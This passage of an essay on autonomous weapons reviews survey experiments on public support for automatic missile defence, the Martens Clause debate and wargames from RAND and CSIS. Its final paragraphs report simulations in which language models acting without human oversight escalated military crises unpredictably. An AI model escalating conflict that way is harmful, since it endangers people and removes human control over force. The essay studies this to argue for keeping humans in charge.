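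The story differs from missile defence in two important ways. The pilot in the story controls the strike, whereas an operator with a nominal veto controls very little, so people may value the operator's presence less. Also, the victims of a mistake in the story are foreign civilians, while a late approval at a battery would mainly harm the country's own troops. Many people would probably give up human control even more readily to protect their own troops.

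Part of the initial aversion comes from a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate. A separate sample of 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentifying the target at an average of about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Test results showing that an automatic mode makes fewer mistakes than a crew could therefore change many people's minds, if those people trusted whoever published the results.

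Among people who read that the drones were equally risky, those who also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths were not significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to choose it.

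This is evidence against the view that open responsibility makes automatic weapons popular. But with only 391 people, the comparison could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points. A sentence about unnamed officers is also a much weaker promise than naming people whom an inquiry could question. The main reasons for naming them do not depend on whether the public likes the idea.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had much the same effect on people in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

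### Protection, threats and the public conscience

Other features of the situation do seem to matter. Surveys by the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz examined whether that opposition persisted once people heard why a military might use such a weapon.

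*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, summarises a 2015 US online experiment that appears to be his. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when they protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, but 41 per cent when they were offensive and worked no better. Support was also higher among people who read that other countries or violent groups were developing the same weapons.

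The 20-point gap is a rare measurement of how people respond to protective and offensive weapons. But the two descriptions differ in effectiveness as well as purpose, so it is unclear from the gap alone how much of it comes from the word "protect". This matters less for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds, which usually both protects soldiers and reacts faster than a person could, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how Americans at the time would have judged it.

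The finding that other countries' weapons affect support is compatible with Rosendorf and colleagues' finding that the type of enemy did not matter. People may care whether an opponent has autonomous weapons without caring whether the opponent is a state.

Carpenter criticised Horowitz's article in a blog post, *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She pointed out that in her 2013 survey a majority of military personnel had also opposed the weapons, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution. The exchange mattered legally because of the Martens Clause, a treaty provision used to judge new means of warfare by the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban cite polls as evidence of those dictates.

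If a few words of context can change support by 20 points, a poll is weak evidence of a settled public conscience in either direction. It is even weaker evidence of legitimacy, which depends on whether people have good reason to accept a use of force, not just on whether they tell a pollster they approve. If the public approves of "human control" because officials have exaggerated what the human does, it might withdraw that approval after an accident.

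Researchers could test that by telling three groups of people that a battery had shot down a friendly helicopter by mistake. One group would learn that an operator had approved the shot, a second that an operator had approved it but had only three seconds to do so, and a third that the battery was in automatic mode under a rule signed by a named commander. Each group would then rate how acceptable the defence was. If the ratings varied as widely as those for the automatic defence in the nine-country survey, researchers would need about 630 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

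### Wargames on deterrence and escalation

In a wargame, players are given imaginary forces and a crisis, and researchers record what they do. This can reveal choices that the writers of a questionnaire would not think to ask about. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, draws on a game in which military forces used AI and autonomous systems during a conventional conflict.

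The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings to signal resolve and commitment. This complicates the argument that human approval makes a state's intentions easier to read, because handing control to a machine also communicated an intention in the game.

In reality, an enemy cannot see whether a destroyer's crew has switched Phalanx to automatic. Automatic mode would work as a signal only if the government announced its use and the enemy believed the announcement. A government that insists a human is always in the loop would find that difficult.

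In the game, autonomous systems also acted so quickly that they caused unintended escalation. A defensive system risks this mainly if it also fires back at the launcher or hits a crewed aircraft by mistake, because the enemy may then retaliate before either government has worked out what happened.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Supporters of the veto should be careful about citing this, because having people aboard is different from having them approve each shot. A destroyer with 300 sailors is still crewed when its gun is on automatic, so an enemy who hesitates to kill them has the same reason to hesitate in either mode.

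The report's conclusion that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis, better supports the case for a human step. An officer might recognise that an approaching aircraft was trying to surrender or turn away, while an engagement rule would use only its course and speed. This again applies to crewed aircraft, since a missile carries no one who could signal.

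A single game cannot show how often automatic systems cause escalation. If one game counts as one trial, and that game escalated, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Even that range assumes that the players and scenario resemble a real crisis. The game is useful for showing that a sequence of events is possible, and planners can then look for ways to interrupt it.

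Repeated games with a comparison group can show more. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that its researchers ran as a randomised trial in early 2023, varying what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI and machine learning. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which was generally to combine several instruments of power.

This is compatible with the RAND game's results because the CSIS players reacted to a rival's general level of technology, while RAND's players chose settings for their own forces and experienced the consequences. The CSIS trial found no observable effect, but it may have missed a small one. Neither exercise compared a defence that needs approval with one that fires by itself, so neither can show which better deters an attack.

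A survey experiment could make that comparison more cheaply. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked experts and members of the public about using force with drones. Among other things, it examined whether people would be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and whether such incidents would escalate. Researchers could use the same method to present former officers with a scenario in which a pilot is killed, varying only whether an officer or an automatic battery had fired. The officers' choice of response would indicate whether attributing the shot to a machine calms a crisis or makes it worse.

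Newer games often replace the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* summarises a simulation in which five such models acted without human oversight and escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate.

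Those models took the place of a government choosing among threats, negotiations and attacks, whereas Phalanx only checks whether a track fits its criteria. The simulations are a reason to keep people in charge of retaliation, but they provide almost no evidence about whether someone should have to approve destroying an incoming missile.
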